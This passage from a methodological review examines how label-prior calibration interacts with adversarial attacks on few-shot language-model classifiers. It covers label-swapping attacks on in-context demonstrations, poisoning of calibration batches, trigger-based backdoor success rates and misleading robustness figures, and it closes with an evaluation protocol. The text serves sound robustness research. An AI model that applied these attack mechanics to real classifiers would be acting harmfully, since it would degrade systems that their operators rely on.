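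Recall for each class would help distinguish these possibilities. *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (2023) reports that, with eight attacked demonstrations on SST-2, LLaMA-13B's recall went from 95.8% to 100% on positive reviews and from 90.0% to 0.0% on negative ones. Overall accuracy fell to about 50%, but the loss was entirely on negative reviews, as would happen with a large shift towards Positive. Recall alone cannot show whether recalibration would restore accuracy, because a model that ignored the reviews and always answered "positive" would have the same recall. Calculating AUC from the label scores under the shared prompt would show whether recalibration could work.

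AUC is less useful when each input has its own attacked prompt, because each prompt can shift the scores by a different amount. Pooling those scores would lower the AUC even if no prompt had lost any information about the reviews. The experimenter should instead run each attacked prompt on a common set of other inputs and use the results to estimate a correction for that prompt. Since this multiplies the number of model calls, the experimenter may have to use only a random sample of the attacked prompts.

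### Swapping labels with and without fixed proportions

Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, come closer to separating the two kinds of loss, although they did not set out to do so. In one attack, they changed the labels of demonstrations but not the texts. In a second attack, which they report was otherwise identical, they also had to keep the labels in their original proportions, so if four of eight demonstrations were positive before the attack, four had to be positive afterwards.

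They used LLaMA-2-7B with eight demonstrations on six datasets and compared ordinary few-shot prompting with several methods that retrieve labelled examples similar to the input. The average results, in percent, were:

| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR, any proportions | ASR, same proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary few-shot prompting | 79.90 | 88.78 | 59.84 |
| Retrieval with BM25 | 81.36 | 90.59 | 53.02 |
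| Retrieval with SBERT | 83.17 | 91.22 | 54.55 |
| Retrieval with Instructor | 82.57 | 88.87 | 56.42 |
| kNN-ICL | 79.98 | 65.20 | 61.40 |

For ordinary prompting, keeping the label proportions fixed lowered the ASR by about 29 points. Majority label bias is a natural explanation. An adversary who can turn a balanced set of demonstrations into one with seven negative labels can use this bias to push predictions towards Negative, but fixed proportions prevent this. Yu and colleagues predict from uncalibrated probabilities, so nothing in their procedure would cancel such a shift.

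The results for kNN-ICL fit this explanation. kNN-ICL combines the model's label probabilities with the labels of the most similar stored examples, so it may depend less on how often each label appears in the prompt. Its ASR fell by less than 4 points on average when the label proportions were fixed.

But fixing the proportions also leaves the adversary with fewer choices. Eight demonstrations with two possible labels can be labeled in 256 ways, but only 70 of these use each label four times. If all eight demonstrations start with the same label, the adversary can't change any of them. An adversary with fewer options will usually succeed less often, even against a model without majority label bias.

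The results for shorter prompts suggest that this matters. From Yu and colleagues' accuracies for ordinary prompting on SST-2, one can calculate these ASRs:

| Demonstrations | ASR, any proportions | ASR, same proportions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5% | 21.5% | 52.0 |
| 4 | 83.0% | 35.1% | 47.8 |
| 8 | 92.3% | 63.0% | 29.3 |

With two demonstrations, an attack that keeps the label proportions fixed can only swap the two labels. If both demonstrations have the same label, as would happen about half the time with random draws from balanced data, the swap changes nothing. The gap narrows as longer prompts give the restricted attack more possible label changes. Majority label bias may still contribute to the gap, but these limits on the attack make it unsafe to attribute the whole gap to that bias.

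Retrieval on TREC, which has six question types, may be another example. When BM25 retrieved the examples, the ASR was 55.56% without the restriction and 9.60% with it. Questions similar to the input often share its type, so most of the labels in many prompts were probably the same, leaving little to rearrange.

Free swaps can also make a prompt more misleading to its reader. Yu and colleagues asked students to label 100 RTE examples after each type of attack. The students labeled 63% correctly after free swaps and 75% after swaps with fixed proportions. The test was small, but it suggests that free swaps may be more confusing for reasons unrelated to a model's preference for common labels.

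The restriction also does not remove every shift in the prior. An adversary can keep four labels of each kind and still put all the negative ones last, where recency bias favours them. The remaining ASR of 59.84% therefore does not measure lost discrimination, just as the 29-point gap does not measure the shifted prior.

Recalibrating the attacked prompts would test more directly whether majority label bias explains the gap. If it does, a good correction should recover much more accuracy after free swaps than after swaps with fixed proportions, bringing accuracy under the two attacks closer together. If the gap remains, the better explanation is that the restricted adversary had fewer label assignments to search or that free swaps did more damage to the evidence. Changing the same number of labels at random under both rules would be a further control, since it removes the advantage of a wider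 search.

Attacks that change labels in only one direction have the same ambiguity. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies models that classify rows of a table from labelled rows given as context. It measures how accuracy changes under several attacks, one of which relabels some malicious rows as benign. Each relabelled row also raises the share of benign examples in the context, so a loss of accuracy could come from the incorrect labels, the new proportions or both. A condition that changes the proportions with correctly labelled rows would help separate the two effects.

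### Small losses from a low starting point

Nothing about the problem of a weak baseline is specific to attacks on demonstrations. Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, compared ways of fine-tuning a language model on 64 labelled examples per class. These methods change the model's weights, unlike the few-shot prompting considered so far. The researchers measured accuracy on ordinary test sets and on AdvGLUE, a collection of adversarial examples that people had checked for validity. Their results for RTE were as follows, with the losses calculated from the accuracies:

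| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic fine-tuning | 56.9 | 53.3 | 3.6 | 6.3% |
| LM-BFF (prompt with demonstrations) | 78.1 | 58.8 | 19.3 | 24.7% |
| PET (several prompts) | 72.5 | 54.0 | 18.5 | 25.5% |
| iPET (also uses unlabelled texts) | 74.2 | 58.1 | 16.1 | 21.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the full training set | 88.4 | 73.0 | 15.4 | 17.4% |

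Classic fine-tuning had by far the smallest loss but also the lowest adversarial accuracy. It was not much better than guessing on the ordinary test set, so it had little accuracy to lose. Across all six tasks, it averaged 66.2% on the ordinary tests and LM-BFF averaged 81.4%, but their adversarial averages were nearly equal, at 50.9% and 51.3%. Nookala and colleagues conclude from the relative losses that LM-BFF is less robust than classic fine-tuning, though they note that classic fine-tuning performs poorly on ordinary inputs.

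Label bias is one possible reason for the low starting point on RTE, but the experiment can't confirm or rule it out, because Nookala and colleagues do not report calibrated results and overall accuracy cannot distinguish a fine-tuned model that favours one label from one that guesses. The relative loss also differs from an ASR because it compares average accuracy on two test sets instead of following each originally correct prediction, and because the adversarial examples were prepared in advance without access to the models under test.

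### The missing side-by-side comparison

A limited literature search, including work from 2025 and 2026, found no study that reports the results of the same adversarial attack on a few-shot classifier both with and without correction of the label prior. Such a study may exist, but for now the size of the distortion in published attack results is unknown.

Kossen and colleagues made the closest comparison. They gave LLaMA-65B demonstrations with correct or random labels and scored its predictions with and without contextual calibration, averaging over 500 random sets of demonstrations. Calibration rarely helped and sometimes made predictions worse, particularly when labels had several tokens. This suggests that recalibration may not recover much accuracy in practice. However, the experiment does not measure how much an attack shifts the prior, because random labels sometimes favour one class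 and sometimes another, whereas an adversary looks for the labels that do the most harm.

Several papers report both calibration and attacks, but the calibration they report is confidence calibration. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), for instance, compares attacks with and without temperature scaling, which does not change the predicted labels for a given set of inputs. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests ways of asking a model how confident it is. One method made the model much less overconfident but also more vulnerable to attack, both in error rate and in how much its stated confidence changed.

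*Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tested Jev, a model trained to make decisions with calibrated confidence, along with similar models. Low calibration error on clean inputs did not carry over to attacked ones. In one configuration with poisoned evidence, accuracy was 36.60% while average confidence was 75.99%. Rejecting more low-confidence answers did not reliably remove the errors. The results do not show whether a preference for one label caused the errors.

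The missing experiment would be fairly simple for a model that returns label probabilities. It would attack the calibrated and uncalibrated predictions using the same prompts and test inputs, and report the accuracy of each before and after the attack. It would also need separate controls to ensure that calibration does not just make the adversary's search less effective.

### Figures to report together

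No single number is enough to interpret a loss of accuracy under attack. A useful report would include the following:

- **Accuracy before and after the attack, with and without calibration.** All four figures should come from the same inputs. The report should also give the accuracy of always choosing the most common label, so that readers can see how much skill the model had to lose.
- **ASR with the number of predictions behind it.** An ASR of 25% has a standard error of about 2.7 points if it comes from 250 originally correct predictions and 6.1 points if it comes from 50. Because calibration changes which predictions are correct at first, the report should also compare both versions on the inputs that both get right.
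- **Accuracy with the old and the new correction.** For an attack on the demonstrations, these are $a_1$ and $a_2$. The report should state how the experimenter estimated each correction and from which texts.
- **Predicted shares and recall for each class.** Overall accuracy can hide the complete failure of a rare class.
- **AUC before and after the attack.** This applies to tasks with two classes and a prompt shared by all inputs. With more classes, the experimenter can calculate it for each pair of labels.
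- **The rate of change without an attack.** If the model's answers are partly random, some will change when the experimenter repeats the same input.
- **What the adversary could change and what it knew.** This includes the limit on edits, whether the adversary used the correct label, and whether it made one attack per input or one for all of them.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) shows why recall matters. It studied a sound classifier trained on data in which trucks made up about 3% of the examples. Changing 0.5% of the training labels made the classifier label 95.7% of trucks as cars, but overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. If a class makes up a share $\beta$ of the test set, misclassifying every example of it lowers accuracy by at most $\beta$.

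*JevAdvBench* (2026) checks for random variation by comparing changes under attack with a noise floor, the amount of change to expect without an attack. It attacks only questions that the model first answered correctly. The noise floor should be close to zero for a few-shot classifier with fixed label probabilities, but it matters more when the experimenter samples generated answers.

The limit on edits can affect ASR as much as the model does. Wang and colleagues' attack had an ASR of 100% against LLaMA-7B on RTE with eight demonstrations. Yu and colleagues used the same kind of attack against LLaMA-2-7B, but let it change at most 15% of the text and only one of the two sentences in each demonstration. Their ASR was 14.32%. The models also differ, so the restrictions may not explain the whole difference, but the two figures can't be used to compare the models' robustness.

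Reports also need to define ASR, because some use a different denominator. For attacks that place a hidden trigger in the data, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* defines ASR as the share of triggered malicious rows that the model labels benign. This measure has the opposite problem from the usual ASR, since a model that already favours "benign" gets a high ASR before the trigger has any effect. In the ten-review example with a bias of +3, the model labels 100% of negative reviews Positive without any attack. Reports that give a targeted ASR therefore also need to give the corresponding error rate on the same inputs without the trigger.

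For the ten reviews with a bias of +1.1 and an attack on the review texts, the main figures would be:

| Measure | Uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 100% |
| Attacked accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| ASR | 25% (2 of 8) | 40% (4 of 10) |
| ASR on the eight reviews both get right at first | 25% | 25% |
| Clean recall, positive / negative | 100% / 60% | 100% / 100% |
| Attacked recall, positive / negative | 100% / 20% | 60% / 60% |
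| AUC, clean / attacked | 1.00 / 0.76 | 1.00 / 0.76 |

The equal attacked accuracies and the uneven recall show that the lower uncalibrated ASR comes from errors the classifier was already making, so it is not an advantage. The identical AUCs confirm that the attack damages the evidence equally in both versions.

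## Running attack and calibration so that neither distorts the other

An attack can corrupt the data that an experimenter uses to estimate the label prior, and calibration can change the scores that guide an attack. If the experimenter ignores either effect, calibration may appear to protect a model, or to weaken it, when it does neither. Four choices decide what the measured accuracy means, and each option answers a different question:

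| Choice | Option | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for estimating the prior | Clean | How much accuracy does a system lose if its operator calibrated it before the attack? |
| Prompt for estimating the prior | Attacked | How much of that loss can recalibration recover? |
| Timing of the estimate | Fixed | Can an attacker beat a correction that never changes? |
| Timing of the estimate | Refitted | Can an attacker beat a system that recalibrates itself? |
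| Attacker's view | Labels only | How well does the system resist someone who sees only its answers? |
| Attacker's view | Label scores | How well does it resist someone who sees how close each edit comes to success? |
| Estimation batch | Clean inputs only | What can an attacker do with one text among ordinary ones? |
| Estimation batch | Attacked inputs included | What happens when the attack reaches the whole batch? |

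### Which prompt to calibrate on, and when

Whether the prior is estimated on the clean or the attacked prompt matters when the adversary edits the demonstrations or the instruction. If the adversary edits only the text to classify, a prior estimated from dummy inputs stays the same, because the rest of the prompt is unchanged. For an attack on the demonstrations, the experimenter needs both priors to separate the accuracy lost through the change in prior from the rest of the loss.

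An attack on demonstrations tries many candidate edits before it settles on one, so it matters whether the prior is re-estimated for each candidate. Keeping the prior fixed adds no model calls, but refitting contextual calibration adds three per candidate, or 1,500 for a search over 500 candidates. If the experimenter searches with a fixed prior and refits only once at the end, the search favours edits that shift the prior, and the final refit removes that shift. The resulting accuracy will look good, but only because the attack targeted a different system from the one finally measured. To test a system that recalibrates itself, the experimenter has to refit during the search, at least for the most promising candidates.

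*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) refits contextual calibration for each order of the labels, though not under attack, using one "N/A" call per order. It replaces any prior below $10^{-10}$ with that value before dividing. This prevents division by zero, but a prior close to the floor still produces a very large quotient. Attacked prompts may produce such priors more often, so they are worth counting.

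Evidence from image classification suggests that keeping a correction fixed can exaggerate an attack's effect. In *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that recognize new classes from described features such as "stripes". These models favour the classes they saw in training, and the usual correction subtracts a constant from those classes' scores. A standard attack lowered accuracy at the constant that had worked best before the attack, but the models still did relatively well at other constants. Peng and colleagues call this a "spurious attack success". They then designed an attack that widens the gap between seen and new classes, and report that it eliminated accuracy at every constant.

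The parallel with few-shot prompts is close but incomplete. Finding the best constant after an attack takes labelled data, which an operator may not have. The stronger attack also can't have worked by shifting every image's scores equally, because a different constant would have reversed the shift.

An attack can affect other parts of the pipeline even when the test set stays clean. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* includes an experiment in which the attacker fills part of the context with genuine, correctly labelled rows that lie close to the opposite class. The experimenters draw the test set first, so the attacker cannot change it. But they fit the scaler, which standardizes the features, on the manipulated context and apply it to the test rows. Any loss of accuracy therefore includes the effect of the changed scaler. A second run with a scaler fitted on clean rows would show the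 size of that effect.

### How rescaled confidence can hide a weakness

Many attacks on text use the model's scores to select edits. TextFooler, for example, ranks words by how much each affects the score, then replaces the important ones with similar words until the label changes. If the scores barely change, the attack cannot identify which words matter.

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), Raina, Tan and colleagues show how much difference this can make. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, an encoder model with about 110 million parameters, to classify film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. They then divided its raw scores by a very low temperature, which raised its average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98% without changing any prediction. Accuracy without an attack stayed at 88.96%, but accuracy under attack rose sharply:

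| Attack | Original model | Overconfident model | Overconfident model, attacker rescales |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (words) | 17.82 | 54.35 | 17.82 |
| PWWS (words) | 20.42 | 59.29 | 20.45 |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 20.11 | 65.60 | 21.64 |
| BAE (words) | 31.39 | 37.71 | 31.39 |

The figures in the last column come from an attacker who undoes the rescaling. The attacker chooses a new temperature that makes the model's confidence fit a labelled validation set, then uses the rescaled scores to search for adversarial texts. Raina and colleagues then tested those texts on the overconfident model. The two models predict the same labels, so a text that fools the rescaled model also fools the original.

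Suppose that removing one word lowers the log-odds of the correct label from 4 to 3. The probability falls from 98.2% to 95.3%, which the attack can easily detect. At a temperature of 0.01, the log-odds become 400 and 300, and a computer rounds both probabilities to 1, so the attack can no longer detect the change. Raina and colleagues compared TextFooler's word rankings for the original and overconfident models and found an average rank correlation of only 0.29. With two labels, rescaling cannot change the word ranking in exact arithmetic, so rounding probably caused much of the disagreement.

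Overconfidence can also arise by accident. One adversarial training method, DDi-AT, normalizes gradients during training, which made the model extremely confident. The method appeared to raise accuracy under TextFooler to 56.54%, but this fell to 18.36% once the attacker rescaled the scores.

Fitting a temperature to a validation set is not always enough. When Raina and colleagues did this for a model they had made underconfident, accuracy under the PWWS attack rose from 25.17% to 27.58%, so the attack became slightly weaker. Accuracy fell to 20.86% when they instead chose the temperature that minimized accuracy under attack on validation data.

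### What carries over to few-shot prompts

These experiments concern confidence calibration in fine-tuned encoders. Raina and colleagues did not attack any few-shot classifier. They tested Mistral 7B with five demonstrations, but only on unattacked texts, and list larger generative models as an open question. The size of the effect also varied between datasets. The same manipulation raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 84.79% on AG News, but only from 5.77% to 16.62% on a set of tweets labelled by emotion. These results are therefore not a basis for expecting a gain of any particular size with few-shot prompts.

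The same problem should affect any attack that relies on scores, because label bias can also push probabilities to an extreme. Suppose a biased prompt gives a review log-odds of 10 for Positive, and removing a word lowers this to 9. The probability changes by less than 0.0001, which is lost if the interface rounds to three decimals. If the experimenter subtracts an offset of 9 from the full-precision scores, the same edit lowers the probability from 73% to 50%. Calibration makes the edit's effect easier to detect, so the attack may succeed more often even though calibration doesn't change the evidence in the review.

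With temperature scaling, the entire 36.5-point gain under TextFooler must have come from a weaker search. Correcting the prior can change attacked accuracy by moving the threshold, improving the search, or both. To keep the search comparable, the experimenter can give the attacker full-precision log-odds, measured from the current threshold, both before and after the correction. With two labels, subtracting a constant then changes how far an edit must move the score, but not how precisely the attacker can measure the edit's effect.

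An attack that uses only the predicted labels provides a further check. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine published image-classifier defences that adjust the input or the model at test time. One defence makes the classifier more confident in whatever it already predicts. Its developers reported 79.2% accuracy under attack, but a label-only attack with 10,000 queries per input reduced this to 66.6%, the same figure as for the classifier without the defence. Because such an attack needs so many queries, an experimenter might run it on only a sample of the test set.

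Linear probe calibration needs particular care because its fitted weights change both the threshold and the confidence. Raina and colleagues had the attacker try to undo overconfidence with Platt scaling, which is also a fitted linear correction. Accuracy under TextFooler averaged 34.55% with a standard deviation of 17.90 points, compared with a steady 17.82% after temperature scaling. An attack guided by the output of a fitted correction may therefore be much weaker than it should be. The experimenter can test for this by repeating the attack at several temperatures with the threshold fixed.

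### When batch calibration looks like a defence

Batch calibration estimates the prior from real inputs, so attacked inputs can change the correction. If an attack lowers the scores of all ten reviews in the earlier example by 3 and the threshold stays at zero, the classifier labels every review Negative, and accuracy is 50%. If the experimenter recalibrates on the attacked batch, the average probability of Positive is about 0.11, which puts the threshold near −2.1. Four of the five positive reviews are above it and all five negative ones are below, so accuracy is 90%. Guo and Yuan average the log-odds instead of the probabilities, which would put the threshold at −3 and restore all ten predictions.

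If the attack lowers the score of only one positive review by 3 and leaves the other nine reviews clean, the threshold moves only to between −0.2 and −0.3. The attacked review's score is −0.5 or lower, which is still below the threshold, so the classifier gets it wrong. The same happens with each of the five positive reviews, so attacking the reviews one at a time leaves accuracy at 50%.

Both results are correct. An operator whose prompt has been altered for every input can recover most of the loss by recalibrating. But someone who submits one doctored review to a website faces a threshold set almost entirely by other people's reviews. An experiment that attacks a whole test set and then calibrates on it measures the operator's case, and should not be presented as showing protection against someone who alters a single input.

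Even when the attack reaches the whole batch, recovery through recalibration depends on every score moving in the same direction. An adversary who knows the labels can lower the scores of positive reviews by 3 and raise those of negative reviews by 3. Accuracy falls to 0%, but the average probability stays at 0.50, so recalibration changes nothing. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) reports a similar failure in a defence that adapts to test data after deployment. An attack that accounted for the adaptation broke the defence, which had previously looked robust.

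Attacked inputs can also cause clean ones to be misclassified. Suppose an adversary edits the three most negative of the ten reviews until the classifier is almost certain they are positive. The batch threshold rises to about 1.2, and two unedited positive reviews, with scores of 0.5 and 1, become Negative. *MedBN* (2024) studies attacks of this kind on models that normalize their internal features with statistics from the test batch. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026), the attacker edits supporting inputs to change the predictions for targeted ones through the same shared statistics.

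In batch calibration, inputs affect each other only through a shared prior, which limits how much one attacked input can distort the results for the others. When the prior is an average of probabilities over $M$ inputs, one input can change it by at most $1/M$, or one percentage point in a batch of 100. An average of log-odds has no such limit, because the more extreme an attacker makes one score, the further the average moves.

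An attack may disturb the calibration correction without changing any uncalibrated label. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) edited images to make classifiers underconfident, overconfident or randomly confident while leaving every predicted label the same. Their most damaging version gave correct answers low confidence and wrong answers high confidence. Existing defences and recalibration methods gave limited protection. Accuracy and ASR cannot reveal such an attack, so a system that withholds low-confidence answers needs a separate test of its confidence. If the system also uses batch calibration, the altered probabilities would enter the average and could change the labels of other inputs, though Obadinma and colleagues did not test this.

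### Recomputed and transferred attacks

A recomputed attack searches for new edits against the classifier under test, while a transferred attack reuses edits found against another version of it. Reusing the uncalibrated model's adversarial texts to test the calibrated one saves computation, but it can make calibration look much more protective than it is.

The ten reviews show how. The uncalibrated classifier has a bias of +1.1, and an edit can move a score by 1.2 towards the wrong label. Suppose the attack program saves an edited text only if it turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, and otherwise returns the original. The accuracies are then:

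| Attack computed against | Uncalibrated classifier | Calibrated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80% | 100% |
| Uncalibrated classifier | 60% | 100% |
| Calibrated classifier | 80% | 60% |

Each transferred attack appears to have no effect. The edits that fool the uncalibrated classifier are to moderately negative reviews, which the calibrated classifier still classifies correctly after the edits. The two weakest negative reviews would be easy targets after calibration, but they are left unedited because the uncalibrated classifier already misclassified them. If the program instead saved the full edit for every review, all four attacked accuracies would be 60%.

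Croce and colleagues found this problem in published work. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on image classifiers, returns the original image by default if the classifier was already wrong or the attack failed. When they transferred its output to one defence, accuracy was 60.9%, compared with 53.9% for the undefended model. When they used an attack that kept its edits on every image, accuracy under the defence fell to 52.2%.

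Transferred edits can be too weak even when the program saves all of them. Another defence that Croce and colleagues tested alters each image before classification to remove any attack. When they transferred edits from the undefended classifier, the defence appeared to raise accuracy under attack from 49.3% to 56.0%. When they attacked the defended system directly, accuracy was 43.8%, so the defence had made the classifier less robust.

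The opposite can also happen. In Raina and colleagues' experiment, the overconfident model kept 54.35% accuracy when the attack was recomputed against it. Reusing the original model's adversarial texts would have given 17.82%, because the two models make identical predictions. Texts from the original model were much less effective against DDi-AT, which had different weights. Under TextFooler, they left its accuracy at 52.47%, far above the 18.36% measured with rescaling.

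Neither kind of attack is always stronger, so an experimenter should run both kinds on each classifier. An input counts as robust only if the classifier gets it right under every attack. Applying this rule only to the calibrated classifier would bias the comparison against it.

### Repeated seeds and separate data

A random seed determines which demonstrations and estimation texts the experimenter draws, and often what the attack tries first, so results can vary widely between seeds. For one variant of DDi-AT, Raina and colleagues report an average accuracy of 50.59% under PWWS, with a standard deviation of 21.23 points. After the attacker rescaled the scores, the average fell to 28.08% and the standard deviation to 2.05 points. Much of the variation apparently came from how well the attack could search, which a single run would not have shown.

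The calibrated and uncalibrated classifiers should use the same demonstrations and test inputs for each seed, so that the experimenter can compare them in pairs. Suppose attacked accuracy over five seeds is 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% without calibration, and 44%, 53%, 65%, 74% and 84% with it. Calibration helped on every seed, by between 3 and 5 points. Without pairing, the average gain of 4 points would look like noise, because each set has a standard deviation of about 16 points.

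The texts for estimating the prior should not overlap with the test inputs. If the experimenter calibrates the clean run on clean test inputs and the attacked run on attacked ones, both the correction and the inputs change, and the experimenter cannot separate their effects. Using the same held-out set for both runs keeps the correction the same. This set should be much larger than the 10 or so inputs that Zhou and colleagues found sufficient without attacks, because more texts give a steadier threshold. If the probability of Positive has a standard deviation of 0.4 across texts, its average has a standard error of 0.13 with 10 texts and 0.02 with 400.

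The test set should also exclude any labelled data used to fit a correction or choose the attacker's temperature, and any inputs used to prepare an attacked prompt that many test inputs will share. Wang and colleagues kept their 15 preparation inputs separate from their test inputs.

### A protocol

The steps below assume that the experimenter has access to label probabilities. Each includes a sign that something has gone wrong.

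1. Write down what the adversary can edit, what it can see, and whether it controls one input or a whole batch. If the description fits both options for any choice in the first table, readers will not know which question the result answers.
2. Set aside separate texts for the demonstrations, the prior, any fitting or tuning, and the test. When the data overlap, the benefit of calibration tends to shrink on fresh inputs.
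3. Calibrate the clean prompt and check predicted shares, recall and AUC before any attack. If most predictions still go to one label although AUC is high, the correction has failed, and later losses will be hard to interpret.
4. Give the attacker full-precision log-odds, measured from the threshold, for both classifiers. Many tied scores, or a label-only attack that succeeds more often than a score-guided one, suggest that the search has lost its signal. So does an attacked accuracy that changes with temperature.
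5. Attack each classifier separately, with the same limits on edits and queries. If edits borrowed from the other classifier do more damage than the recomputed ones, the recomputed attack is too weak.
6. Test each set of edits on the other classifier too, including edits that failed and edits to inputs that were wrong from the start. If many of the transferred texts are identical to the originals, the program has discarded those edits.
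7. If the adversary edits the prompt, measure accuracy with the clean prior and again with a new one. To test a system that recalibrates itself, refit during the search as well. A large recovery after a single refit at the end may mean that the attack did little except shift the prior.
8. For batch calibration, estimate the prior on held-out clean texts and attack one input at a time. Run the whole-batch attack as a separate condition. If accuracy rises with the share of attacked inputs in the batch, or untouched inputs change label, the attack is altering the correction.
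9. Repeat everything with at least five seeds and report the difference between the classifiers for each one. If calibration helps with some seeds and hurts with others, the average alone does not support a claim in either direction.
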